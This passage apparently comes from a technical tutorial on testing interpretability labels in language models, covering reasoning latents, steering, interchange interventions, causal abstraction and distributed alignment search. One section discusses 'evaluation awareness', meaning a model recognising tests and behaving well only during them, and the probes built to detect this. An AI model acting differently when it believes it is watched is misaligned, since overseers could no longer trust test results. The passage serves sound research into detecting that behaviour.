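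| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

The share in the three token-driven classes ranged from 43% to 96% across the paper's 22 configurations. The abstract gives a range of 45% to 90% for all 22, but that range covers only the 14 in the main text. The other eight use different models or rankings. The two lowest values, both 43%, come from Gemma 2 models, where insertion generally had much weaker effects.

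Chance alone can't explain the results, even though taking the strongest of eight responses makes a large effect more likely. With 500 extracts in each group, the standard error of d is about √(2/500), or 0.06, so even the lowest cut-off is more than three standard errors from zero. A latent that insertion does not affect would have less than a 1% chance of reaching that cut-off in any of eight attempts.

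The more important question is how much we can infer about a label from a small effect. If activations followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean that the average extract with an insertion scored higher than 58% of the extracts without one, and a d of 0.8 would raise that to 79%. A weakly token-driven latent might therefore respond slightly to the inserted words and much more to reasoning. In one Gemma 3 configuration, insertion raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, almost the 558 that Ma and colleagues measured on reasoning text, but it raised the median only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text.

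All eight methods insert tokens chosen because they activate the latent. Inserting random tokens would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the text, just as the Paris/Lyon pair does for city names. The strict criteria are also open to a reasonable objection, because they count a response to "Wait, let me" as a failure. A passage that begins with those words often does go on to reason about something, so a latent that represents "reasoning is probably under way" should respond to them.

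### Counterexamples from a language model

Ma and colleagues then tried to refute the "reasoning" label for 248 of the context-dependent latents, taking at most 20 from each configuration. They gave another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, each latent's top tokens and some of the texts that activated it, and had it guess what the latent detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- False positives: text without reasoning that fits the guess and should activate the latent. A text counted if it reached more than half of the latent's maximum on the original reasoning texts.
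- False negatives: paraphrases of the top-activating reasoning texts that keep the reasoning but should leave the latent inactive. A paraphrase counted if it stayed below 5% of that maximum.

For a latent with a maximum activation of 40, a text counts as a false positive only if its activation exceeds 20, and as a false negative only if its activation stays below 2. This favours the latent, since activations between the two thresholds don't count against it. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early if it had three successes of each kind. It then used all the evidence to decide whether the latent was a genuine reasoning feature. It rejected all 248 latents, 236 with high confidence.

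An appendix gives the number of latents at this stage as 153, but the results tables add up to 248. According to the appendix, 75% of the searches ended within two rounds, so at least three of the first ten attempts of each kind usually succeeded. These successes are therefore more than the few odd exceptions that a determined search can find to almost any label. The success rate doesn't measure how often labels fail on ordinary text, because Gemini aimed each attempt at the latent's weak point.

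The published examples vary in quality. One latent activates strongly on a text that divides four bananas between two friends in the first person ("I should divide the total number"), but is almost inactive on a paraphrase that does the same division impersonally. This is strong evidence against labelling it a reasoning feature. A false positive for another latent is "First, I need to catch my breath", written by someone who has run to the office. Another supposed false positive is less convincing because it is a plan for checking tyre pressure, which many readers would call practical reasoning. Some paraphrases also drop the deliberation and keep only facts, such as a plain statement that generative AI is advancing rapidly. These form label-changing pairs with their originals, so a good reasoning feature should become inactive on the paraphrase.

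Gemini both wrote these texts and judged the latents, so its interpretation of "reasoning" affects the result twice. The finding that none of the 248 latents passed is therefore less certain than the many individual cases in which a latent clearly activates on a phrase. Human readers who have not seen the activations could check whether each text contains reasoning. Running the procedure on a latent with an undisputed label would also show how often it rejects a correct label.

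Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents selected by contrast. They don't rule out latents that respond to both a phrase and some aspect of reasoning, or a representation of reasoning spread over many latents.

### Why a sparse dictionary might keep the phrase

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect such results. They model the activation on a reasoning text as

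h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait". The vector g stands for everything that varies between reasoning texts, and it is spread randomly and evenly over k − 1 other directions. The dictionary has one latent for each direction and pays a penalty of λ for each unit of activation.

Under this penalty, the best code reduces every coordinate by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue is a single large coordinate, so it survives. The rest is divided among so many coordinates that nearly all of them are too small. The theorem bounds the average squared length that remains of this part:

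b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

For example, let a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, with 100 directions besides the cue. The cue's coordinate shrinks from 1 to 0.75. The other coordinates are typically around 0.1, well below the cut-off of 0.25, and at most 1.4% of their combined squared length remains.

The theorem assumes that reasoning texts share no direction apart from the cue. If they did share one, it would also be a single large coordinate, and the dictionary would keep it. The theorem therefore explains how an SAE could miss reasoning that is spread out in this way, but it can't show that reasoning in real models is spread out. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments.

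### Separating evaluation from its format

A model's ability to tell when it is being tested matters for safety, because a model that behaves well only during tests would make them misleading. Researchers have looked for this "evaluation awareness" by training linear probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. The direction such a probe learns is a feature labeled as evaluation awareness, but it may track format instead, since benchmark questions often come with four answer options.

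Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on prompts that varied in format separately from whether they were evaluations. She had a language model rewrite real user requests as benchmark-style questions. She also used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as evaluation prompts in a casual format. The table shows how often two probes classified each type of prompt as an evaluation.

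| Prompt | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four types |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual line from a benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User request | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User request in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

A user request and its rewritten version form a control pair for "evaluation". In about 94.5% of these pairs, the rewriting moved the standard probe's output across its threshold. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so editing by a language model could not alone explain the result. The standard probe's training prompts were also matched for length.

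The other results are harder to interpret. An opening line from a dialogue gives little sign of a test, so the standard probe's 0% may be reasonable. Devbunova retrained the probe on examples from all four sources and tested it on other examples from the same sources, so it could have learned to recognise the datasets without learning what makes something an evaluation. She used one model and acknowledges that some of the datasets are only stand-ins. Her results show that the standard probe responds to format, but they don't establish that the retrained probe responds to context.

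Even when the format is fixed, paired inputs can differ in more than the concept being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a direction from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, which differ only in wording that suggests evaluation or deployment. According to the paper, the direction is unlikely to capture anything unrelated. But the wording changes in every pair, so the direction could represent particular phrases.

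Noël tested this possibility by placing the same tasks in six evaluation framings and six ordinary ones, which gave 36 directions per model. Two directions built from the same framings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). Directions built from different framings had a similarity of only 0.37. A researcher therefore gains almost nothing by adding tasks within the same framing, and needs many different ways of saying that a prompt is a test. About 27% of the variance was common to all the framings. This shared part is a better candidate for the label than any single direction, but it would also need testing on new wordings.

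Noël also examined a popular set of prompts for scoring these directions and found that a classifier that only counted words could separate its two classes almost perfectly. A high score on that set is therefore weak evidence for the label, whatever prompts the researcher used to build the direction.

### What a change of input cannot show

Even if a feature's activation changes on every label-changing pair and no control pair, the feature might carry information that later layers don't use. To test for influence, the researcher has to change the feature while keeping the input fixed. Sofroniew and colleagues did this by steering, which means adding a direction to the residual stream while the model runs. When they added the "blissful" direction to the tokens that described certain activities, the model chose those activities more often. When they added "hostile", it chose them less often.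 The emotion directions can therefore influence the model's choices, which the researchers could not have learned from the Tylenol prompts.

Steering results can also be ambiguous. Ma and colleagues added three of their top-ranked latents, each at twice its maximum activation, and accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They describe the results as minimal changes or degradations, but two of the drops are large. The latents may matter for reasoning, or steering this strongly may disrupt the model whatever the latents represent. Replacing the activation with a value the feature takes on a real input would be a fairer test.

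## Swapping a feature's value between two runs

In an interchange intervention, the researcher alters the run on one input, the base, and copies the feature's value from the run on another, the source. For example, the base could be "People in Zurich mostly speak", which the model completes with "German", and the source "People in Geneva mostly speak", which it completes with "French". To test a feature labelled "language", the researcher would take these steps:

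1. Run the network on the source and store the feature's value at a chosen layer and token position, say layer 12 at "Geneva".
2. Run the network on the base as far as layer 12, and overwrite the feature at "Zurich" with the stored value. Leave the rest of the state alone.
3. Let the remaining layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the answer with those from the two unaltered runs.

If the label is right, the new answer should be "French". If it is still "German", the model may not use this feature for language, or it may also store the language elsewhere. For example, a layer before layer 12 could already have copied the city's language to the word "speak", which the swap doesn't change. An unrelated answer such as "the" suggests that the swap disrupted the computation.

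Two extreme cases can be used to check the code. If the same input serves as both base and source, the output should not change. If the researcher copies the entire state at every token position, the output must match the source's exactly, because the later layers receive the same numbers as in the source run. Copying the entire state doesn't test any label, whereas swapping only a feature's value can, because it leaves most of the base's state in place.

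Huang and colleagues, in their 2023 study of GPT-4's neuron labels, write the test as an equation:

τ(M with a ← z, run on b) = τ(M(s)), where z = GetVals(M(s), a)

M(s) is the complete state of the model on the source s, and GetVals reads the value of the feature a from it. The function τ extracts the behaviour of interest from a state, here the next word. The right-hand side is the source's answer because the two inputs share a template and differ only in the labelled variable. If they also differ in other ways, the prediction must come from an explicit causal model of the task.

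The stored value can also come from a run that the researcher has already altered. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, call this a recursive interchange intervention. Suppose swapping the "language" feature changes the answer, and the researcher suspects it does so through one component in layer 20. The researcher can store that component's value during the altered run and insert only this value into a fresh run on Zurich. If the answer changes again, the effect can travel through that component alone.

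### Neurons, directions and subspaces

If the feature is a neuron, the researcher replaces one number in the list. A direction involves many numbers at once, so the swap has to change the state's component along that direction and nothing else. Let h_b and h_s be the states in the base and source runs, and let d be a vector of length 1 that points along the feature. The new state is

h_new = h_b + d dᵀ(h_s − h_b)

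Here dᵀ(h_s − h_b) is a single number, the difference between the feature's values in the two runs. Multiplying it by d gives a vector that the researcher can add to the base state.

For example, let h_b = (2, 1), h_s = (0, 5) and d = (0.6, 0.8). The feature's value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 in the base run and 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4 in the source run. The difference is 2, so the swap adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) to h_b, which gives (3.2, 2.6). The swap doesn't change the base state's component along (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to d. That component is −1 both before and after.

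| State | Component along d | Component at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Base (2, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| Source (0, 5) | 4 | 3 |
| After the swap (3.2, 2.6) | 4 | −1 |

The component along d now matches the source, and the other component still matches the base. The individual coordinates do not follow this pattern. The first rose from 2 to 3.2 even though it is 0 in the source, so a researcher who inspected single neurons might conclude that the swap had gone wrong.

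The formula requires d to have length 1. With d = (3, 4), which points the same way but has length 5, it would add (30, 40), which is 25 times the correct amount. If d has a length other than 1, the researcher has to divide the added vector by the squared length of d.

The same method can swap a subspace. If the columns of a matrix D are orthonormal directions, the new state is h_b + D Dᵀ(h_s − h_b). Adding more directions copies more of the source, until D spans the whole space and h_new equals h_s, which is whole-state patching. If the directions overlap, swapping each one separately and adding up the changes would count the overlap twice, so the researcher should orthonormalize them first. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns D by training.

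### Sparse autoencoder latents

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a state only approximately. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the state as

h = Σᵢ fᵢ(h) vᵢ + b + ε(h)

where fᵢ(h) is the activation of latent i, vᵢ is the direction that this latent adds to the reconstruction, b is a constant and ε(h) is the error, which is whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. A researcher who wants to swap a set S of latents can do it in two ways.

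One is to add only the decoded change:

h_new = h_b + Σᵢ∈S (fᵢ(h_s) − fᵢ(h_b)) vᵢ

The other method is to change the activations in the list of latents, decode the whole list and use the result as the new state. This gives the first method's vector minus the error ε(h_b), because the decoder's output doesn't include the error. Suppose the autoencoder reconstructs the base state (2, 1) as (1.8, 1.1), so the error is (0.2, −0.1). If the swap raises one latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) by 2, the first method gives (3.2, 2.6) and the second gives (3.0, 2.7).

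With full decoding, even a swap between two identical inputs changes the state, so the researcher can't tell how much of an effect comes from the latent. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) decoded the full list of latents and noted that the resulting state includes the method's own error as well as the intended edit. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms from the residual stream, they severely disrupted the two models they studied.

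Keeping the error has a drawback too, because ε(h_b) may contain part of the information about language. That part will still indicate German after the swap, so a correctly labelled latent may fail to change the answer. Swapping a latent also matches the source less exactly than swapping a direction does. If the researcher runs the autoencoder again on h_new, the swapped latent may not have its source value, because the directions that latents read from and write to generally overlap with those of other latents.

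### Why the value should come from a real run

The simplest alternative is to set the feature to zero, a form of ablation. This can show that the model needs the feature, but not what the feature represents. If zeroing a "language" feature turns "German" into "the", the feature could represent language, the fact that the sentence is about a city, or something the model needs for any answer. If the label is right, swapping in the value from the Geneva run should produce one particular word out of many thousands, which a disrupted model is unlikely to produce by accident.

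Zero is also not a neutral value for most features. If the direction in the example takes values between 2 and 4 on every city, then 0 is a value the later layers have never received, and it doesn't mean "no language". SAE latents are an exception, since they are zero on most inputs. Marks and colleagues compare pairs of inputs where they can, and set latents to zero when they have only one input. Another option is to use the feature's average over a dataset. This is at least a typical size, but an average of German and French may not represent any language.

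Steering adds α·d to the state, with a strength α that the researcher chooses. In the worked example, α = 2 would have the same effect as the swap. But on another base where the feature is already at 3.5, adding 2 would push it to 5.5, beyond its value in either of the original runs. A swap adds the difference between the feature's values in the two runs, so the amount adjusts to each pair.

Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of steering four small language models, and report that setting a feature to the same constant can have drastically different effects on different tokens and prompts. When steering with latents, they therefore set the chosen latent to a multiple of the largest latent activation in the current state. This makes it dominant everywhere, but they still had to tune the multiple for each method and model. Steering often made the text less coherent, and asking for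 the topic in the prompt worked better.

A strong enough push will often change the output, so if a researcher raises α until the expected word appears, the result is weaker evidence for the label than success at a strength fixed in advance. Using a value from another run removes the need to choose α, but it doesn't guarantee a realistic state. The vector (3.2, 2.6) combines a component from the Geneva run with the rest of the Zurich run's vector, and perhaps no sentence would ever produce it.

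### Measuring the change in the output

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model's most likely answer is the predicted one. When the predictions come from a causal model, this is called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Accuracy doesn't register changes too small to alter the top answer, so researchers often also use the logit difference. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities, and the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

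For example, suppose the model gives these probabilities:

| Run | "French" | "German" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2% | 80% | −3.7 |
| Base after the swap | 30% | 45% | −0.4 |
| Source | 85% | 1% | 4.4 |

The swap fails on accuracy because "German" is still the most likely answer. But it raises the logit difference by 3.3, about 40% of the way from the base value to the source value. The feature therefore affects the choice between the two languages, but other parts of the network still push the output toward "German".

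The logit difference is also incomplete, because it compares only two words. If the swap had left "French" at 0.2% and "German" at 0.3%, the difference would still be −0.4, but the model would almost certainly output a different word. Researchers should report both measures, along with the probability of the predicted answer.

Marks and colleagues use the difference in log-probability to find out which latents matter for subject–verb agreement. For the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers", their metric m is log P("are") − log P("is"), and the effect of a latent is m after the swap minus m before it. An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of latents at each site, so swapping them one at a time would take too long. They estimate the effect from the gradient, which is the rate at which m changes as the latent's activation a changes:

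estimated effect = (∂m/∂a) × (a_source − a_base)

This needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that yields all the gradients at once. The estimate assumes that m changes at a constant rate as the feature goes from its base value to its source value. In the first layers this assumption often failed, and the estimate was too small. Averaging the gradient over ten points between the two values made the estimate much more accurate. These estimates are good for narrowing down a list of candidates, but testing a label still requires the actual swap.

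### GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues took 300 labels from the top 0.6% by score and tested them on new sentences. Precision (0.64) and recall (0.50) were modest. On a measure that combines the two, GPT-4's labels scored 0.56 and labels assigned to random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's labels clearly captured something about the neurons.

That advantage mostly disappeared when they read several neurons together. A probe trained on the 16 neurons whose labels were most similar to the one under test scored 0.73, while a probe trained on 16 random neurons from the same layer scored 0.69. Information about most concepts is apparently so widespread that almost any handful of neurons contains some of it.

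For the swaps, Huang and colleagues first grouped the labels into four broad concepts: numbers, verbs, times and locations. These covered about 80,000 neurons. For each concept they wrote two tasks, using only cases that GPT-2 XL got right. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. Copying the value from a prompt about one country into a prompt about another should change the model's answer to the first country's capital.

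They ranked the neurons in a layer by how confidently GPT-4 had assigned the relevant label, and swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, up to the whole layer. They compared this with two other ways of choosing neurons:

- Random choice, which shows how much any group of that size can do.
- Choice by activation, which takes the neurons that respond most to the concept's words in the test prompts and least to the other words.

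Choosing neurons by GPT-4's labels beat choosing them at random only for numbers, while choosing them by activation did far better on every task. So the layers did contain neurons that carried the concepts and affected the answers, but the labels mostly didn't help find them.

The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4, because the activation method could use the test prompts. The broad groups also hide differences between labels, since a neuron for two-digit numbers and one for quantities both counted as "number". These problems less easily explain why using the labels to decide which neurons to edit worked only about as well as choosing neurons at random.

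Neurons may be poor units for such labels, since swapping a single one never had the predicted effect in these tests. Marks and colleagues measured how many parts of a model they had to keep, with everything else set to its average, to preserve its performance on subject–verb agreement. In the small model Pythia-70M, about 100 latents and error terms preserved most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons preserved only half. In Gemma 2 2B the figures were about 500 and 50,000. The comparison favors the latents, because each error term is a whole vector and can carry much more information than one neuron. Even so, ablating a few of the most important latents and error terms was enough to eliminate the models' performance, while doing the same with neurons required ablating hundreds or thousands.

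### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had more success with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin, or it could first work out that the state is Texas.

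The features in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) come from a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million units, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each unit reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to rebuild the output of the neurons in that layer and all later ones. By tracing how the units affect one another, a researcher can draw a diagram of the steps that lead to an answer. But the diagram describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, and the imitation may reach the same answer in a different way. The researcher has to intervene on the original model to check whether it follows the same steps.

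Lindsey and colleagues labelled a group of these features "Texas". They found a matching "California" group by running the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

Suppressing features without replacing them had given much less specific results. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it named something that was not a capital. These results fit the labels, but many other answers would have fit them too. If the labels "Texas" and "California" are correct, replacing the "Texas" features with the "California" ones should produce one specific answer, "Sacramento".

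Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, which no real input would produce, and they chose how strongly to activate its replacement, so this was not a pure interchange intervention. They also tried replacing Texas with places that are not US states, and had to activate those features more strongly. They suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the steps the model uses for this prompt.

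Their examples are also selected. They say the method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. However, they chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects of intervening, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. *ADAG* (2026), a paper on describing such diagrams automatically, reports that Arora and colleagues found very similar steps for this question in Llama 3.1 8B, again by interpreting diagrams by hand.

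Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They found it on the sum 36 + 59, but it was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model was about to predict the year 1995. The year of a *Polymer* volume is its volume number plus a year ending in 9, so the last digit of the date depends on the same sum. When they replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Someone relying on a label like "sums in arithmetic exercises" would not have expected this change.

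### Changing the operation, the word or the language

The same study also tested three variables separately. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They labelled one group of features for the operation (finding an opposite), one for the word it applies to ("small") and one for the language of the prompt.

| Replacement | Expected answer |
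|---|---|
| "Opposite" features with "synonym" features | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| "Small" features with "hot" features | An opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language features with those for another language | An opposite of "small" in the new language |

The model answered as expected in each case. The first two replacements test whether the features exclude information about language, as well as whether the model uses them, because the features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts. If they had also carried the language, the model might have answered a French prompt in English. It kept answering in French, but the features could still contain a small amount of information about English that was outweighed by other information about the language, such as the French words in the prompt.

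The researchers set the synonym features to six times their value on the English prompt, and the answer didn't change until about four times that value. A true interchange would use the natural value, so the model would have kept giving an opposite. Perhaps the transcoder captures only part of how the model represents the operation, and the rest still represents "opposite". The result supports "synonym" as a description of what the features can make the model do, but it doesn't show that they normally determine the operation by themselves.

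### Exchanging two concepts within one run

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a version of the swap that needs no source run. For every word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction that, averaged over many texts, most directly makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. The word serves as the label. To replace "spider" with "ant", they measure how much of each direction the state contains and exchange the two amounts. If v₁ and v₂ are the two directions and V = [v₁ v₂], the steps are

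c = V⁺h, then h_new = h + V(c′ − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which takes the overlap between the directions into account, and c′ is c with its two entries exchanged. If c = (5, 1), then c′ = (1, 5), and everything at right angles to both directions stays the same. "Ant" thus gets the strength that "spider" had, which is a plausible size but not necessarily the value it would take in a text about ants.

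Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8 before the swap and 6 after it. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step like this one, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The "ant" direction might include a small component for the number 6, in which case the exchange would insert the answer directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the directions for the two answers and compared the layers at which each exchange took effect. If exchanging the animals worked by inserting the numbers, both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth. The animal exchange took effect about 17% earlier, so the model seems to use the animal before it has computed the number. The same question arises for Texas and California, since a feature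 that mostly promoted "Sacramento" would also have changed the capital.

They then tested whether one exchange would work for several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" should change the capital, language and continent that the model names, and in their example it did. However, only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words produced the predicted answer, and 101 did at double the strength. The exchange worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present along its direction. The formula explains this, because exchanging two small entries of c changes almost nothing. Such a failure doesn't show that the concept is unused, because the model may represent it along a different direction.

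Gurnee and colleagues also built directions by a more common method, averaging the model's states over prompts that imply the same concept. They split each direction into a part made of up to 25 word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28%. That fell to 6% when they held the relevant word directions at their original values, which prevented later layers from restoring the concept in those directions. Most of a direction that reliably indicates a concept can therefore have little to do with how the model uses that concept.

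The effect of a swap can also depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish, and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" at the words of the accompanying question. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. They conclude that the model uses this direction to answer questions about the language and not to write in it. Since they made the swap only at the words of the question, the model could also have taken the language for its continuation from the passage.

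In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, Lindsey and colleagues changed the language of the answer by replacing features they had labelled as language detectors. "Language" would be a natural label for both kinds of feature, yet the two swaps had different effects. A researcher testing such a label therefore has to state before the swap which outputs should change and which should not.

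## Scoring swaps against a causal model of the task

When the base and source inputs differ in several ways, the correct answer after a swap may differ from the correct answer for either input. To find it, the researcher writes the task as a causal model, a small program with a named variable for each step. The researcher then makes the same swap in the program and the network and compares the outputs.

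The theory behind this comparison, causal abstraction, defines when a simple causal model accurately summarises a more complicated one, such as a neural network. Geiger and colleagues (2021) divide the method into three stages. The researcher proposes a causal model, looks for parts of the network that might correspond to its variables, and tests the match with interchange interventions. Geiger and colleagues call this pairing of variables with network parts an alignment. Labelling a feature "carry" amounts to aligning it with one variable in a causal model of addition.

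### Swapping the carry in an addition

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use the addition of two-digit numbers as an example. Their causal model follows the method taught in school. If the first number has tens digit a₁₀ and ones digit a₁, and the second has b₁₀ and b₁, the steps are:

- The carry C is 1 if a₁ + b₁ is at least 10, and 0 otherwise.
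- The ones digit of the answer is the last digit of a₁ + b₁.
- The digits before it are a₁₀ + b₁₀ + C.

Suppose the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. The carry is 1 in the base, because 7 + 5 = 12, and 0 in the source, because 0 + 7 = 7. If we run the causal model on the base but set C to 0, the ones digit is still 2, but the tens digit is 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The predicted answer is therefore 32, which is neither the base's answer (42) nor the source's (77).

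The researcher then runs the network on 17 + 25 and replaces the feature labelled "carry" with its value from 30 + 47. If the network outputs 32, the result supports the label. If the feature instead represents the ones digit of the answer, the swap should change the output from 42 to 47.

A network can add correctly without computing a carry in this way, so the causal model is itself a hypothesis about how the network adds. Mueller and colleagues found at most weak evidence of a carry variable in the two language models they tested.

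### Interchange intervention accuracy

Let H be the causal model, N the network, V the labelled variable and f the feature. For a set D of pairs, each with a base b and a source s, the interchange intervention accuracy is

IIA = (number of pairs in D for which N(b, with f ← f(s)) = H(b, with V ← V(s))) / |D|

The left side of the equation is the network's output on the base input after the feature takes its source value. The right side is the causal model's output after the same change to the variable.

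The score depends on which pairs are in D. In their theoretical paper, Geiger and colleagues define IIA relative to a probability distribution over interventions. They point out that if the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy, whichever feature is tested.

Similarly, a feature that has no effect on the output passes whenever the labelled variable has the same value in both inputs, because the causal model then predicts the base's ordinary answer. Of the 100 combinations of two ones digits, 45 produce a carry. If the researcher draws pairs at random, the carry is the same in both inputs about half the time (0.45² + 0.55² = 50.5%), so a feature with no effect gets an IIA of about 50%.

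In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) avoid this problem on one task by also reporting two other scores. Sensitivity is the IIA on pairs that change the variable, and invariance is the IIA on pairs that leave it the same. A feature with no effect would get 100% for invariance and close to zero for sensitivity, at least on a task where every change in the variable changes the answer.

### Working out what the rival labels predict

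The pair 17 + 25 and 30 + 47 distinguishes the carry from the answer's ones digit, but not from every other possible feature. For example, a network might have a feature for "both ones digits are at least 5", which guarantees a carry, and detect the remaining carries, such as the one in 9 + 3, elsewhere. The base's ones digits (7 and 5) meet this condition and the source's (0 and 7) don't, so swapping this feature would also remove the carry and produce 32.

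To find a better pair, the researcher can write a causal model for each rival label and compute what it predicts:

| Base | Source | Carry | Both ones digits at least 5 | Answer's ones digit | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 = 42 | 30 + 47 = 77 | 32 | 32 | 47 | 77 |
| 30 + 47 = 77 | 19 + 23 = 42 | 87 | 77 | 72 | 42 |
| 17 + 75 = 92 | 11 + 71 = 82 | 82 | 82 | 92 | 82 |

The second pair separates all four labels. The source, 19 + 23, has a carry, but one of its ones digits, 3, is less than 5. If the feature represents the carry, the swap should raise the answer from 77 to 87. If it represents "both ones digits are at least 5", its value is the same in both inputs, so the answer should stay at 77.

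A high IIA supports every label that makes the same predictions on the pairs used, so the general rule is to compute each rival label's predictions and choose pairs on which they differ.

Random pairs usually include some on which the right and wrong labels make different predictions, but too few to make the wrong label fail clearly. If a feature represented "both ones digits are at least 5" and the researcher labelled it "carry", the label would pass on 73% of random pairs, with a sensitivity of 56% and an invariance of 90%. The two labels make different predictions on the other 27%, so "carry" would score 0% if the researcher used only those pairs and 100% if they used only the rest.

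The third pair in the table comes from *MIB*. Half of the benchmark's addition pairs are random, and Mueller and colleagues designed the other half so that swapping the carry always changes the answer. In this pair, the tens digits of the inputs and the ones digit of the answer stay the same, which makes unintended side effects less likely. But the predicted answer, 82, is also the source's answer, so a feature that represented the whole answer would pass too. If the other designed pairs are like this one, such a feature would score about 50% overall without representing the carry separately. A feature with no effect would score about 25%, because it would pass on half of the random pairs.

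The same rule works for multiple-choice questions. Mueller and colleagues hypothesise that a language model first finds the position of the correct choice and then looks up the letter next to it. Suppose the base question labels its choices A, B, C and D. The source question labels them Q, R, S and T, and its second choice is correct. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer "B", the second letter in the base. Swapping in the source's letter should make it answer "R". If the source had also used A to D, the expected answer would be "B" for both swaps.

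*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) applies this approach to candidate causal models that fit the same observations. Its method searches for interventions on which the candidates disagree and keeps the candidates that predict the result. In its experiments, choosing at random from all interventions required more than four times as much probing as choosing at random from those on which the candidates disagree. No such procedure can rule out a model that isn't among the candidates.

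### Learning which subspace to swap

A swap can also fail because the researcher has chosen the wrong part of the state. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that outputs True only if its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. It has two neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

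The output is True if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), copying x₁ from the source should change the output to True. The first neuron, h₁, seems a natural place to look for x₁. Its value is −0.34 in the base and 0.60 in the source. Copying the source value into the base while leaving h₂ at 0.94 gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays False.

The problem is that each neuron mixes both inputs, but the state's component along the direction (0.94, 0.34) is exactly x₁. Swapping that component changes the state from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28). The sum is now 1.88, so the output is True, as the causal model predicts.

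In a large network, nobody can read the right direction off the weights. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues propose, finds it by training:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and the number of dimensions k.
2. Start with a random rotation R, an orthogonal matrix that replaces the neurons' axes with new ones. The first k new axes span the candidate subspace.
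3. For each pair, rotate the base and source states, copy the first k coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back and run the remaining layers.
4. Compare the output with the causal model's prediction, and use gradient descent to adjust R so that the predicted output becomes more likely.

The training loss is the cross-entropy

L(R) = −Σ log p(y* | b, s, R)

where the sum is over the training pairs, y* is the output the causal model predicts for the pair, and p is the probability that the network gives it after the swap. The network's weights and the causal model stay fixed, so training changes only which subspace the researcher swaps.

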